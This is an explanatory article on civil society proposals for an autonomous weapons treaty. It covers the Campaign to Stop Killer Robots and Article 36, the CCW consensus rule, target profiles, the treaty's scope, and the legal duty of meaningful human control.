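# Civil society proposals for an autonomous weapons treaty: meaningful human control as a legal duty

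## The coalition, the talks and the turn to treaty elements in 2019

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select a target and then applies force to it. Naval mines, landmines and some missile-defence guns already work this way. A ship's hull, a footstep or an incoming rocket triggers them without anyone checking the particular target first. In the 2010s, better sensors and software raised the prospect of weapons that could operate like this against many more kinds of target, over wider areas and for longer. Governments began to discuss whether the existing law of war was adequate for such weapons.

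Since 2013, several non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have asked for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, meaning a treaty or a protocol to a treaty rather than a political declaration or guidelines. Their central phrase is "meaningful human control", which means human control over the use of force that is substantive enough for a person to make, and answer for, the legal and moral judgement about an attack. For years this principle had little legal detail. In 2019 the organisations started to set out what a state would have to do, and stop doing, to uphold it.

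### The organisations

Representatives of seven NGOs founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign) in New York in October 2012, according to its *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the statement it issued at its London launch the following April. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, lists more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries on its *About Us* page. Most of these members campaign, while the treaty proposals came from a handful of people in three places.

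Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign from 2012 to 2021. Its Arms Division had already led the coalitions behind the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Its partner on autonomous weapons was the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. In November 2012 the two published *Losing Humanity*, an early and lengthy report on the dangers of such weapons. Article 36, a small British non-profit that specialises in weapons law, is named after a provision on the scrutiny of new weapons in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons in March 2012, before the Campaign existed.

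The proposals came from a small, closely connected group. Bonnie Docherty, who drafted the Campaign's treaty papers, worked for both Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, according to the author's note to Docherty's *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*. Richard Moyes wrote the corresponding papers for Article 36, and both were spokespeople at the 2013 launch. Their texts mostly agree, but that agreement shows coordination and is weak evidence that experts working independently would have reached the same design.

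### The CCW and its consensus rule

The formal talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty adopted in 1980. The convention contains general provisions, and its protocols set the rules for particular weapons. There are five protocols so far, covering undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 126 member states in July 2023, any of which may propose a further protocol. Because the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before anyone had used it, campaigners hoped the CCW would do the same for autonomous weapons.

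CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons informally in 2014. In 2017 they moved the discussions to a Group of Governmental Experts, which has held the formal talks since. By the end of 2019 the group had agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles.

Decisions there require consensus, which Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, define as the absence of a formal objection. This is a weaker requirement than unanimity. A state that dislikes half of a text can let it pass by staying silent when the chair asks for objections and put its reservations on the record afterwards, but any single state can block the text by objecting.

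The CCW's consensus rule is hardly written down. Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in Disarmament Insight (2011) that the convention only requires members to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and that the rules of procedure never use the word "consensus". Delegates adopted the convention without a vote in 1980 because, according to Rosert's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), they could not agree on how to vote. Caughley still thought that a new protocol needs consensus and that votes were possible only on lesser decisions. Rosert, a political scientist at Hamburg, cites a 1995 opinion of the UN's legal office that the members are free to choose another procedure, and she recommends a two-thirds majority. Members had not changed the procedure by early 2026, when Ebo and Prizeman still described the CCW as a consensus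 body.

Military powers take part in the CCW partly because its consensus rule means nobody can outvote them, and a treaty negotiated without them may bind only states that never planned to build the weapons. But the rule also lets a few states block progress. Because of objections inside the CCW, willing states negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions separately, in the Ottawa and Oslo processes. Human Rights Watch's *Countering consensus through humanitarian disarmament* (2021) reports that a few countries prevented progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons at the CCW's review conference in December 2021. States can also use procedural decisions as leverage. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024), Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the November 2024 annual meeting unless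 the other states restricted observers, and the delegates met informally instead.

Rosert nevertheless has a decent argument against leaving the talks. She writes that opponents who keep hearing the case for restrictions sometimes change their positions, and that they would hear it less if supporters of arms control met on their own.

### The legal terms

The debate draws on three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or carry out an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. *Targeting people* (Brehm 2019), a paper for Article 36, notes that these steps include doing "everything feasible" to verify that the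 law does not protect the target. All three rules require judgement about particular circumstances, and campaigners worry that a commander who does not know where, when or what a weapon will strike has little to base that judgement on.

The treaty proposals also rest on the difference between a prohibition and a positive obligation. Traffic law, for example, prohibits drunk driving and obliges drivers to keep their brakes in working order. Anyone can obey the first rule by not driving, but the second requires drivers to act, and people can disagree about whether they did enough.

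The CCW has the same pairing. Its protocol on blinding lasers forbids their use and transfer, while its 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war requires states to clear unexploded munitions. Rosert calls the 2003 protocol fairly weak because it makes the contaminated country, rather than whoever fired the munitions, responsible for clearing them. A positive obligation can be binding and still fall short if the drafters assign it to the wrong party or require too little.

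### What the Campaign wanted before 2019

The coalition's founding demand was that states outlaw "fully autonomous weapons" completely and in advance, so that nobody could develop, produce or use them. Its reason was to preserve human control. At the launch, Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, called human control essential, and the coalition said it wanted to stop states taking people "out-of-the-loop" in decisions about targets and attacks.

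The launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not specify how much human control would be enough, and it described the weapons it wanted banned inconsistently, as attacking "without any human intervention", without further human involvement once launched, or without human supervision. The Phalanx, an American gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, can fire by itself once switched on, while a crew member watches and can override it. A ban on weapons that need no further human involvement would cover the Phalanx, but a ban on unsupervised weapons would not. If the ban applied only to weapons that attack without "any human intervention", read literally, an army could avoid it by having a soldier press the start button.

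This was partly due to loose drafting, but also because a ban describes what must be absent, so the drafters could say that human control was missing without defining it. Some of them had seen the gap early. In April 2013, in Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, Moyes asked the British government to commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks", which at least specifies what a person has to control. Article 36 published a paper on the key elements of such control in April 2016, and Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic sent CCW delegates a memorandum on it the same month. But the Campaign's public demand hardly used these ideas. In Human Rights Watch's *Growing international movement against killer robots* (2017), the demand was still for a pre-emptive ban on weapons that attack with no human input. By August 2018, UNA-UK (2018),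 a member of the Campaign, was describing both a ban and a treaty to retain meaningful human control, without details.

Rosert and Frank Sauer, sympathetic academics outside the coalition, made the same point in IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020). They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike other weapons, cannot be banned as a category, and that a treaty should prescribe meaningful human control instead. A landmine is an object an inspector can pick up, whereas autonomy is a way of operating that many different weapons can have.

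### Three statements in one year

The Campaign's language changed during 2019, though not steadily. At the expert group's session in March, Human Rights Watch, speaking as a co-founder of the Campaign, asked for a sixth CCW protocol that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons and require meaningful human control over "critical combat functions". It did not link the ban to the duty. If members could not agree in November to start negotiating, it would look to the UN General Assembly or to an independent process like those of Ottawa and Oslo.

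In June, Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, connected human control to the ban. Her *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, made on behalf of what was then a coalition of 112 organisations, urged states to negotiate an instrument "to require meaningful human control over the use of force and thereby prohibit" the weapons. "Thereby" makes control the primary duty and the ban one of its consequences, so anyone who argues this way must eventually spell out what control consists of. Wareham had also replaced "critical combat functions" with "the use of force", a phrase wide enough to include policing.

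In a speech at the CCW's annual meeting in November, the Campaign changed its description of the weapons. According to the text Human Rights Watch published, it now objected to systems that select and engage targets "on the basis of sensor processing" and do not allow for meaningful human control. The new wording describes a mechanism that an engineer could check, whereas the 2013 wording relied on the absence of a person. But the Campaign again put the ban first and ended the speech with a call for "a new international ban treaty".

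Wareham and Kantack (2020), in *Report on Activities*, counted 30 states in favour of a ban and about a dozen against any new law. They named eight of the opponents, including Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and France. China was among the 30 but wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, not their development or production. The November meeting gave the expert group two more years to work on "aspects of the normative and operational framework", wording that did not commit any state to a treaty.

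### The founding papers

Four papers set out the proposals. The earliest is *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019), a discussion paper for Article 36 from August 2019. Moyes wanted to give states a common way to describe the weapons, so that they could ask concrete questions about where to draw lines. A target profile is the set of sensor-detectable conditions under which a system will apply force, such as a weight, a heat shape or a radar signature. Moyes thought the CCW was avoiding the political choices a treaty needs, and wrote with a future group of willing states in mind.

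The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots presented its *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) at a side event of the CCW meeting on 13 November 2019. Docherty prepared the paper with students from the Harvard clinic. It sets out what a treaty should contain but leaves the exact wording to negotiators. The paper cites Moyes on which weapons to cover and on weapons that target people. The International Human Rights Clinic (2020) describes a year of work with the Campaign, in which the team reviewed government positions, legal precedents and technical publications.

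Later that November, Article 36 (2019) published a policy note, also by Moyes, that sketched a structure for regulation and turned it into questions for each government to ask itself. In February 2020, a companion paper of frequently asked questions, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Docherty, 2020), expanded on the Campaign's text and answered objections to it.

The Campaign and Article 36 differ a little in emphasis. Article 36's note has no separate general duty, only a broad category of weapons divided between bans and obligations. The Campaign put the general duty first, to guide the reading of everything else and to close loopholes. It was more cautious about weapons that target people: its November text suggested that a treaty "could" ban them, where Article 36 supported a ban outright, and by February Docherty was listing that ban as part of the proposal. The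 structure that came out of the four papers is:

- a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force;
- a ban on weapons that by their nature cannot be meaningfully controlled;
- a ban on weapons that target people;
- positive obligations for all other autonomous weapons systems, covering the user's understanding of the weapon, its predictability and reliability, and the time and area in which it operates.

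## Which weapons the proposed treaty would cover

The duties and bans in the 2019 papers would apply only to weapons within the treaty's scope. The drafters took their definition from Richard Moyes, who based it on how a weapon comes to fire, regardless of how sophisticated it is.

### From sensor to strike

In Article 36's *Target profiles*, Moyes describes a process in which a sensor collects data about its surroundings, a machine compares the data with the weapon's target profile, and, if they match, the system applies force at that time and place. A person has switched the system on and may have limited where and for how long it runs, but nobody evaluates the data between detection and strike.

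The equipment can be simple or advanced. In a landmine, a spring sets the target profile. Some torpedoes respond to an acoustic signature, and some anti-tank munitions to the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle. In *Target profiles and labels*, a podcast for Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) give the example of missile defences that combine a radar signature with speed and direction of travel. The sensor, computer and launcher can also be on different platforms. Stop Killer Robots' policy brief *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) therefore applies the term "autonomous weapons system" to any system that someone has set to respond to a target profile in this way.

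Moyes distinguishes these weapons from older ones by what the commander specifies. Someone who fires an artillery shell or drops an ordinary bomb chooses a "where and when" because they believe the target will be there, and the weapon needs no description of the target. Even if a computer helps with the aim or the intelligence is wrong, a person has decided that force should land at that place and time. The user of an autonomous weapons system specifies a "what", a kind of thing, and sensor readings determine the time and place. Moyes took the idea from remarks by the researcher Heather Roff at a CCW meeting in 2016.

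Some shells complicate the category slightly because a sensor in the fuse determines when they explode. Moyes excludes them because the gunner has already chosen the spot and the shell's path makes the sensor reading inevitable.

Armies like weapons that let them specify a type of target rather than a location because they can attack things whose position they do not know, react faster than a person could, and cover an area for hours. But according to Article 36's policy note of November 2019, the user of any weapon in this category does not know exactly where and when force will land, or exactly what will trigger it.

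### What a mine's profile leaves out

Moyes uses landmines to explain the uncertainty about triggers. An antipersonnel mine might explode when something presses on it with more than roughly 10 kg. The army that laid it wanted to hit enemy soldiers, but the mine's target profile contains nothing about soldiers. A farmer, a schoolchild, a cow and a truck all press harder than that, so they all match the profile.

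An anti-vehicle mine might have a threshold of 150 kg. Most people could walk over this mine safely, though anything that sets it off would also set off the 10 kg mine. The higher threshold removes most of the unintended victims, but not all of them. Moyes cites research at Loughborough University, done for the British organisation Landmine Action, which found that a child can easily exert more than 150 kg of downward force while skipping, momentarily meeting a threshold meant to identify vehicles.

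If developers narrowed a profile until hardly anything unintended matched it, the weapon would start to miss its real targets. Moyes's example in the podcast is a tank that stands at an odd angle or in the shade of a tree. Nobody wants to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a munition that falls to the ground because it did not recognize a tank, so developers have a reason to leave profiles fairly loose.

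The harm this mismatch causes also depends on where the weapon is used. A munition that responds to the heat of vehicle engines may do little unintended harm in a desert where only armoured vehicles are moving, but it could kill many civilians on a road they share with military vehicles.

Some participants in the talks have suggested fixing this with a second profile of things the weapon must not hit. The usual example is a weapon that switches itself off when it detects an ambulance. Moyes is sceptical because the law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas this weapon would spare only those with the right markings. Ambulances also come in many shapes, and their markings are not always visible. Commanders who trusted the feature might also use the weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided. He is less concerned about a ship's missile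 defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the setting is controlled and the things to avoid are few and easy to identify.

Diplomats argued about profiles long before 2019, though they didn't use the word. The negotiators of the 1997 landmine treaty had to deal with anti-vehicle mines whose anti-tampering devices might make them behave like antipersonnel mines, and CCW members later had a similar argument about sensitive fuses. Russia told them in 2003 that modern fuses could classify an object with a probability above 0.95, which would still allow up to one error in twenty classifications.

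### A broad scope with narrower restrictions

In the Campaign's 2020 question-and-answer paper, Docherty describes the treaty's scope as broad and its restrictions as narrower. Governments would have to examine every weapon in scope, but the treaty would ban only those whose design is itself unacceptable. Positive obligations would apply to weapons that somebody could use without meaningful human control. Docherty favors a broad scope so that no troublesome type of weapon goes unexamined.

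"Narrower" slightly overstates the difference. A user could lose meaningful control of almost any weapon that fires on sensor data by leaving it running long enough, so some duty would apply to nearly every weapon in scope. Article 36's policy note is more explicit about this, placing obligations on every system it does not ban.

The design still has a big practical advantage, because the definition doesn't depend on a legal judgement about whether human control is "meaningful". If the treaty covered only weapons that lack such control, a government could exempt its own weapon by declaring the control adequate, and nobody could apply the rules to it.

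The Campaign also wants to drop the word "lethal" from the CCW's term for the weapons. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), Elizabeth Minor told the expert group that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it. She asked delegates not to narrow the broad description in their rolling text any further. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made a similar request in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

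### "Automatic" and "autonomous"

Some governments wanted a much smaller category. They wanted to discuss only "autonomous" weapons and leave out "automatic" ones, which they considered more predictable. Moyes collected several of their statements. France and Germany told the CCW in April 2018 that the subject was fully autonomous weapons, "which do not exist to date". In 2019, Germany said an autonomous system had to evaluate a changing situation "without reference to a set of pre-defined goals" and reason its way to a response. Switzerland disagreed, arguing that a very simple weapon could still be highly autonomous in its critical functions.

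Moyes refused to use the distinction. Both labels describe systems that apply force in response to sensor data without a person intervening, so the governments were subdividing a category they had never described. He also thought some of them were worried that a treaty would restrict weapons they already owned. But he agreed that predictability matters, and he addressed it in the rules. A machine that sets its own goals would presumably have to write its own target profiles, and a treaty can ban that. His approach uses one of several prohibitions to deal with the feature Germany had proposed as the boundary of the whole subject.

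Moyes has the stronger argument. Predictability depends on where somebody uses a weapon as well as on how it works, as the engine-heat munition shows, so two officials with different battlefields in mind could label the same weapon differently. The drafters themselves still use some of the old vocabulary. Docherty calls Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence "automatic" in the same passage that places them within the treaty.

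The definition does not require artificial intelligence either. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the expert group has mostly taken the same approach, although the policy debate is mainly about advances in AI. If the definition required AI, a government could argue for years about whether its software counted as AI.

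### Sorting real weapons

In Stop Killer Robots' *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a leaflet that outlines the treaty structure, Article 36 classified three existing weapons: Phalanx, the Brimstone anti-tank missile and the Super aEgis II sentry gun. The wording it used is also enough to classify most other weapons.

| Weapon | What leads to the use of force | In scope? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
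| Ordinary shell or bomb | A person chooses the time and place | No | Existing law only |
| Antipersonnel mine | Pressure above about 10 kg | Yes | Ban, because it targets people |
| Super aEgis II in automatic mode | Detection of a person | Yes | Ban, because it targets people |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Pressure above about 150 kg | Yes | Positive obligations |
| Phalanx, Iron Dome | Signature of an incoming missile or rocket | Yes | Positive obligations |
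| Brimstone, released over a target area | Signature of a vehicle | Yes | Positive obligations |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | A particular radar signal | Yes | Positive obligations |
| Drone homing in on an object a person picked | A person's choice, then sensor tracking | No, while it keeps to that object | Existing law only |
| Software that recommends targets | A person's decision to act on the recommendation | No | Separate rules proposed |

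A loitering munition circles over an area and dives when it detects its target. The proposed treaty would clearly cover the radar-seeking kind, because the user launches it without knowing which radar it will strike, if any. Minor pointed out in the podcast that something unintended can enter the area while the munition is circling.

Other weapons count as autonomous only in certain settings. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode an operator engages each target, and in auto-fire mode the system does so by itself. It is an autonomous weapons system only in auto-fire mode, even if an operator can override it, because it does not need the operator's input to fire. The proposed bans extend to development and production, so a government would presumably have to examine any weapon with such a mode, even if its crews never used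 it.

Some current attack drones are harder to classify. A pilot picks out a target on a screen and the drone then steers itself into it, which is useful when jamming cuts the radio link. In an endnote, Moyes puts these weapons in a separate category. Nobody fixes the exact point of impact, but a person has chosen a particular object, or at least a particular sensor image of it. The drone falls outside the proposed treaty's scope because a human evaluated the data.

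A drone is not an autonomous weapons system while it follows the target its pilot picked. But if it loses a truck behind some trees and locks on to a different truck on the far side, the drone has selected the target itself and has become an autonomous weapons system in mid-flight. Moyes offers no test for when an object stops being the one the person chose, and a treaty would need one. Inspectors would also struggle, because a drone's wreckage may not show whether the pilot or the drone chose the final target.

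Stop Killer Robots and its member Human Rights Watch give inconsistent accounts of current weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Ukraine's Saker Scout, Russia's Lancet and Israel's Harpy among autonomous weapons that use AI in critical functions. An undated Stop Killer Robots web page says there are no verified reports yet of weapons that choose a target by sensor and attack without human approval. That is wrong by the Campaign's own definition, since landmines have done this for generations, and the ICRC counts the anti-missile defences on warships as autonomous weapons already in use. The Campaign probably meant newer, AI-driven weapons. The error is minor, but governments that want to limit the treaty to future weapons could use it to support their case.

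### The objection from missile defence

The most common worry about the broad scope is that it would cover weapons hardly anyone objects to, such as the defensive systems Phalanx and Iron Dome. A missile can reach a ship before its crew has time to assess the threat, and governments that rely on these systems do not want a treaty to interfere with them.

Docherty replies that these systems work within tight limits and in fairly controlled settings, fire at munitions, not people, and allow a human to override them. They therefore seem to be under meaningful human control already, and the final treaty "would be unlikely to restrict their use". Article 36 does put Phalanx under positive obligations in its leaflet, but expects these to promote practices that certain militaries already follow.

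A defence ministry might reasonably ask for a written exemption for weapons such as missile defences, but the case against one is fairly strong. Minor and colleagues point out that missile defences have fired on civilian aircraft by mistake because the aircraft matched the target profile. These weapons are acceptable largely because of how crews use them, and that can change. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces have generally used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and often under supervision. It says they are now loosening the limits on where and against what they use them. If a treaty exempted a device by name, the exemption would still apply after its owner had moved it into a city.

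Future upgrades are a bigger problem for the Campaign. Docherty's assurance was about Phalanx as it worked in 2020, and the leaflet lists "black box" systems among the weapons to be banned, including those whose target profiles come from machine learning. If a navy added a learned classifier to its missile defence, a lightly regulated weapon might become illegal, even if the upgrade made it better at hitting missiles and less likely to hit airliners.

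### Software that recommends targets

A newer complaint is that the definition does not cover much of the AI that armies now use to find targets. Decision-support systems analyze intelligence and recommend people or places to attack, and a human decides how to act on the recommendation. Human Rights Watch names Israel's Lavender and Gospel as systems that use data to classify people or objects. It also cites reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help select munitions in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Arms Control Today (2026) also describes Maven as helping to identify targets in those strikes.

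Decision-support systems fall outside the scope, because nothing fires until a person has acted on the recommendation. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapons system that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if somebody believes the output and acts on it. But people tend to trust a machine over their own judgement (automation bias), and an operator can end up approving recommendations passively, in which case the difference from an autonomous weapons system is a few seconds and a keystroke. A government could exploit this by adding an approval button to a weapon, telling operators to press it every time, and claiming that the treaty no longer applied.

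States could bring these systems into the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or do nothing specific about them. Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between these systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of these options, and that the choice is political.

Article 36 wants separate rules for AI-based targeting. On 27 March 2026, Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, called on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. These rules would prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions, give people a right to keep their personal data out of these systems, and require states to disclose which AI-targeting functions they use and what harm results. Guyot and Moyes proposed them in addition to the treaty on autonomous weapons,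 which they still wanted states to start negotiating that year. In June, Human Rights Watch joined the Campaign's call for an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions, and also kept this separate from its demand for a treaty.

Keeping the two apart makes sense because a limit on where a weapon operates would not restrict software that produces a list of names, and a right over personal data is irrelevant to a gun that shoots at missiles. Merging them would also reopen a definition that governments have argued over for years.

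The new proposal's ban on AI as the "primary basis" would still let a commander use an AI-generated list as long as something else counted for more, and Guyot and Moyes do not explain how anyone would check. They write that the pattern so far is more attacks with little human evaluation, but give no figures. Human Rights Watch has more evidence. It has documented four Israeli digital tools in Gaza that rely on faulty data, though only some of the Israeli tools it has studied use AI.

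Without such rules, only the 2019 design's general duty to keep meaningful human control might apply to an operator who approves every target. Docherty attached that duty to the use of force itself, so it applies whatever kind of system produced the target.

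## The general duty to keep meaningful human control

The first obligation in the Campaign's 2019 paper would require states that join the treaty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force.

### A duty about conduct

Docherty tied the duty to the use of force rather than to a kind of machine so that it would last. A treaty drafted in 2019 that listed machines would go out of date as engineers built new ones.

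The general duty is also meant to cover cases that the detailed rules miss. Suppose the treaty let a munition search for targets for no more than an hour, and an army wrote software that launched a new one every hour for a week. Each munition would stay within the limit, but the army would still breach the general duty because nobody would have made a judgement about any launch after the first. The duty would also guide interpretation of the rules. If two governments disagreed about whether a ten-minute briefing is enough for an operator to "understand" a weapon, they would have to ask whether the briefing leaves the operator in control.

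The paper is unclear about how far the duty extends. Read on its own, the phrase "the use of force" covers even a soldier firing a rifle or approving a targeting program's recommendation. But the treaty as a whole applies only to weapons that use sensors to select targets. Negotiators would have to choose between the two readings.

The phrase also covers policing, because both humanitarian law and human rights law regulate the use of force. They regulate it differently, and Docherty notes that the treaty may have to allow for this. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), the memorandum to CCW delegates, shows how large the difference can be. In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote that police officers must remain "personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". For armed conflict it asked only that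 any machine autonomy be under meaningful human control. The police standard seems to rule out any weapon that fires on a sensor reading, while the military standard allows some such weapons. A treaty with a single duty would have to hold armies to the police standard or set two levels of control.

The drafters gave up the focus on individual attacks to get this wider reach. Article 36's original phrase was meaningful human control "over individual attacks", and Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the organisation with putting human control at the centre of the debate. Article 36 (2016) explained that it chose the word "attacks" because the law of war requires judgements about each attack, so a human has to assess each one. An attack can include several strikes on several objects, but it needs some boundary in space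 and time. Article 36 worried that armies with autonomous weapons would be tempted to count a long operation as one attack, with one judgement at the start.

Police do not launch attacks in this sense, so a duty that covers them needs a different term, such as "the use of force". But it is unclear what counts as a single use of force, so a government could claim to control its use of force in general while nobody assessed particular strikes. The 2019 proposal relies on its limits on time and area to separate one use of force from the next.

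### What control consists of

Docherty sorted the ingredients of control into three groups, drawing on governments' statements and expert publications.

| Group | Purpose | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | To let people judge whether force is lawful and ethical | Understanding of the operational environment; understanding of how the system works, including what it might identify as a target; enough time to deliberate |
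| Technological | To build the means of control into the weapon | Predictability and reliability; the ability to relay relevant information to the operator; the ability of a human to intervene after activation |
| Operational | To restrict when, where and against what the system operates | Time between the human's legal assessment and the use of force; duration of operation; nature and size of the area; permitted types of target |

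The paper treats none of these as sufficient by itself. An antipersonnel mine is very predictable, but the army that laid it cannot control who sets it off. An abort button is of little use unless the weapon sends the operator a clear picture of what it is about to hit and the operator has time to look at it.

Article 36's 2016 paper already contained most of this, and it also counted a framework of accountability as an element of control. That framework would cover the commander and the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon. The Campaign's paper treats accountability as a reason for control, no longer as part of it. This makes the duty easier to check, because an inspector can examine a weapon and its orders before anything goes wrong. But nothing in the three groups establishes who is accountable for a manufacturing fault.

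In November 2019, Docherty did not specify which components would become legal conditions and suggested that further study of the technology could help to decide. By June 2020 Docherty was firmer, writing that the treaty should make such components prerequisites for meaningful control, but still did not say which ones.

Making the ability to intervene after activation a legal condition would have large military consequences, because states could not use a weapon that keeps operating after the enemy has jammed its radio link. If it were only one factor, an army could compensate for a lost link by limiting the weapon to a small area and a short running time. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, counts the ability to work through jamming among the key advantages of weapons that run without supervision. Armies that share this view would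 resist making the ability to intervene a condition.

### The choice of words

Governments at the CCW have mostly agreed that humans must have a role in the use of force, but they differ on whether to call it "control", "judgement" or "intervention". Docherty, in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons Frequently Asked Questions*, prefers "control" because it covers action as well as thought. An officer can judge an attack correctly but have no means of making the machine comply.

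"Intervention" is weaker in a different way, since people can interfere with a process without directing it, so occasional oversight might be enough. Docherty supports this with a 1986 ruling of the International Court of Justice, which found that the United States had intervened unlawfully in Nicaragua by funding the contra rebels, but that this funding did not give it "effective control" over them. The ruling does set a lower bar for intervention than for control, but it concerned one state's interference in another's affairs, so it has little bearing on an operator who can abort an attack.

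The choice between "control" and "judgement" could affect whether decisions made during a weapon's design satisfy the duty. The United States and Israel have both argued for "appropriate human judgment", and since 2012 American policy has required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it. According to Human Rights Watch, Israel told the CCW in 2014 that a requirement of meaningful human control was unnecessary because people already exercise such judgement when they design, test and deploy weapons. If judgement during design counts, an engineer could exercise it years before an attack. It is harder to argue that the engineer controls an attack that nobody has planned yet.

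Docherty borrows Article 36's reasons for choosing the word "meaningful". It is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context and "effective" on outcomes, and it suggests human meaning rather than an administrative procedure. The worry about "effective" seems reasonable, because a defence ministry could say that a weapon that reliably hits the right kind of object is under effective control, even if nobody understood the particular attack.

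Article 36 itself did not think the choice of the word "meaningful" should delay progress. It pointed out that "appropriate", "sufficient" or "necessary" would be just as vague until governments had defined the control they wanted. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* calls the whole phrase "meaningful human control" a "placeholder". Campaigners could probably give up "meaningful" without losing much, as long as they kept "control".

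### Is the standard too vague for a treaty?

In March 2019 the American delegation told the expert group that the term "meaningful human control" "obscures rather than clarifies the genuine challenges". Miller explains that ambiguous terms help diplomats to agree but have little value as legal obligations. The United States might take the duty to mean that weapons must carry out their commanders' intentions, while a more cautious state might take it to mean direct human control of everything the weapon does. Both could sign the treaty and then accuse each other of violating it.

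Docherty replies that the law often relies on standards like meaningful human control. Under the rule of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for the acts of troops under the commander's "effective command and control". A similar test determines whether a state is responsible for what an armed group does. Court rulings, commentaries and government positions clarify such terms over time.

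Courts can clarify a vague standard of control, but slowly. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice did not explain what would have amounted to "effective control". In 2007, 21 years later, it ruled on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia and Montenegro and specified that, to be responsible for an armed group's violations, a state must have controlled each operation in which they occurred, not just the group's actions overall. The Campaign's papers propose reporting, verification and regular meetings of member states, but no court. National courts might clarify "meaningful" to some extent, since Docherty also wants states to pass criminal laws. They would have little to start from, because the judges in the earlier cases were interpreting "effective", an adjective the drafters rejected. Docherty's legal examples of "meaningful" concern consultation with indigenous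 peoples and with communities affected by land deals.

"Effective control" in these cases also differs in purpose because it sets a threshold for blame. A court asks after the event whether the defendant had control, and a defendant who lacked it avoids liability, so a commander can be legally safer with less control. Under the proposed treaty, lacking control would itself be a violation, even if the weapon hit no unlawful target. Docherty's 2020 reply would have been stronger with an example from Human Rights Watch's 2016 memorandum, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention obliges states to "prevent, reduce and control" marine pollution, which makes control something a state must do.

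Command responsibility is also about people. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, reviews the signs of effective control that International Criminal Court judges listed in 2016 in the case of the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba. They include the power to promote and discipline troops, control over finances, and whether the commander represents the movement's ideology, none of which makes sense for a missile. The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias think some of the signs can be adapted, because a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon or confine it to an area. Spadaro answers that commanders make such decisions about all their weapons, and other weapons are not considered subordinates. Spadaro has the stronger argument, since the doctrine also requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot have the necessary intent.

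Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that commanders often lack the technical knowledge to anticipate how these systems will behave, which makes it hard to say what a commander "should have known".

The analogy shows that a treaty can work with an open standard, which is all Docherty claimed, but no one can determine from the existing case law how much control over a weapon is enough.

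Miller derives the requirements of meaningful human control from commanders' ordinary duties. On this account, a weapon's design must let commanders understand its capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least the time and space in which it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected. The first two requirements are close to Docherty's components. Miller is an army lawyer from a government hostile to the phrase "meaningful human control", so this overlap is decent evidence that the phrase has some content.

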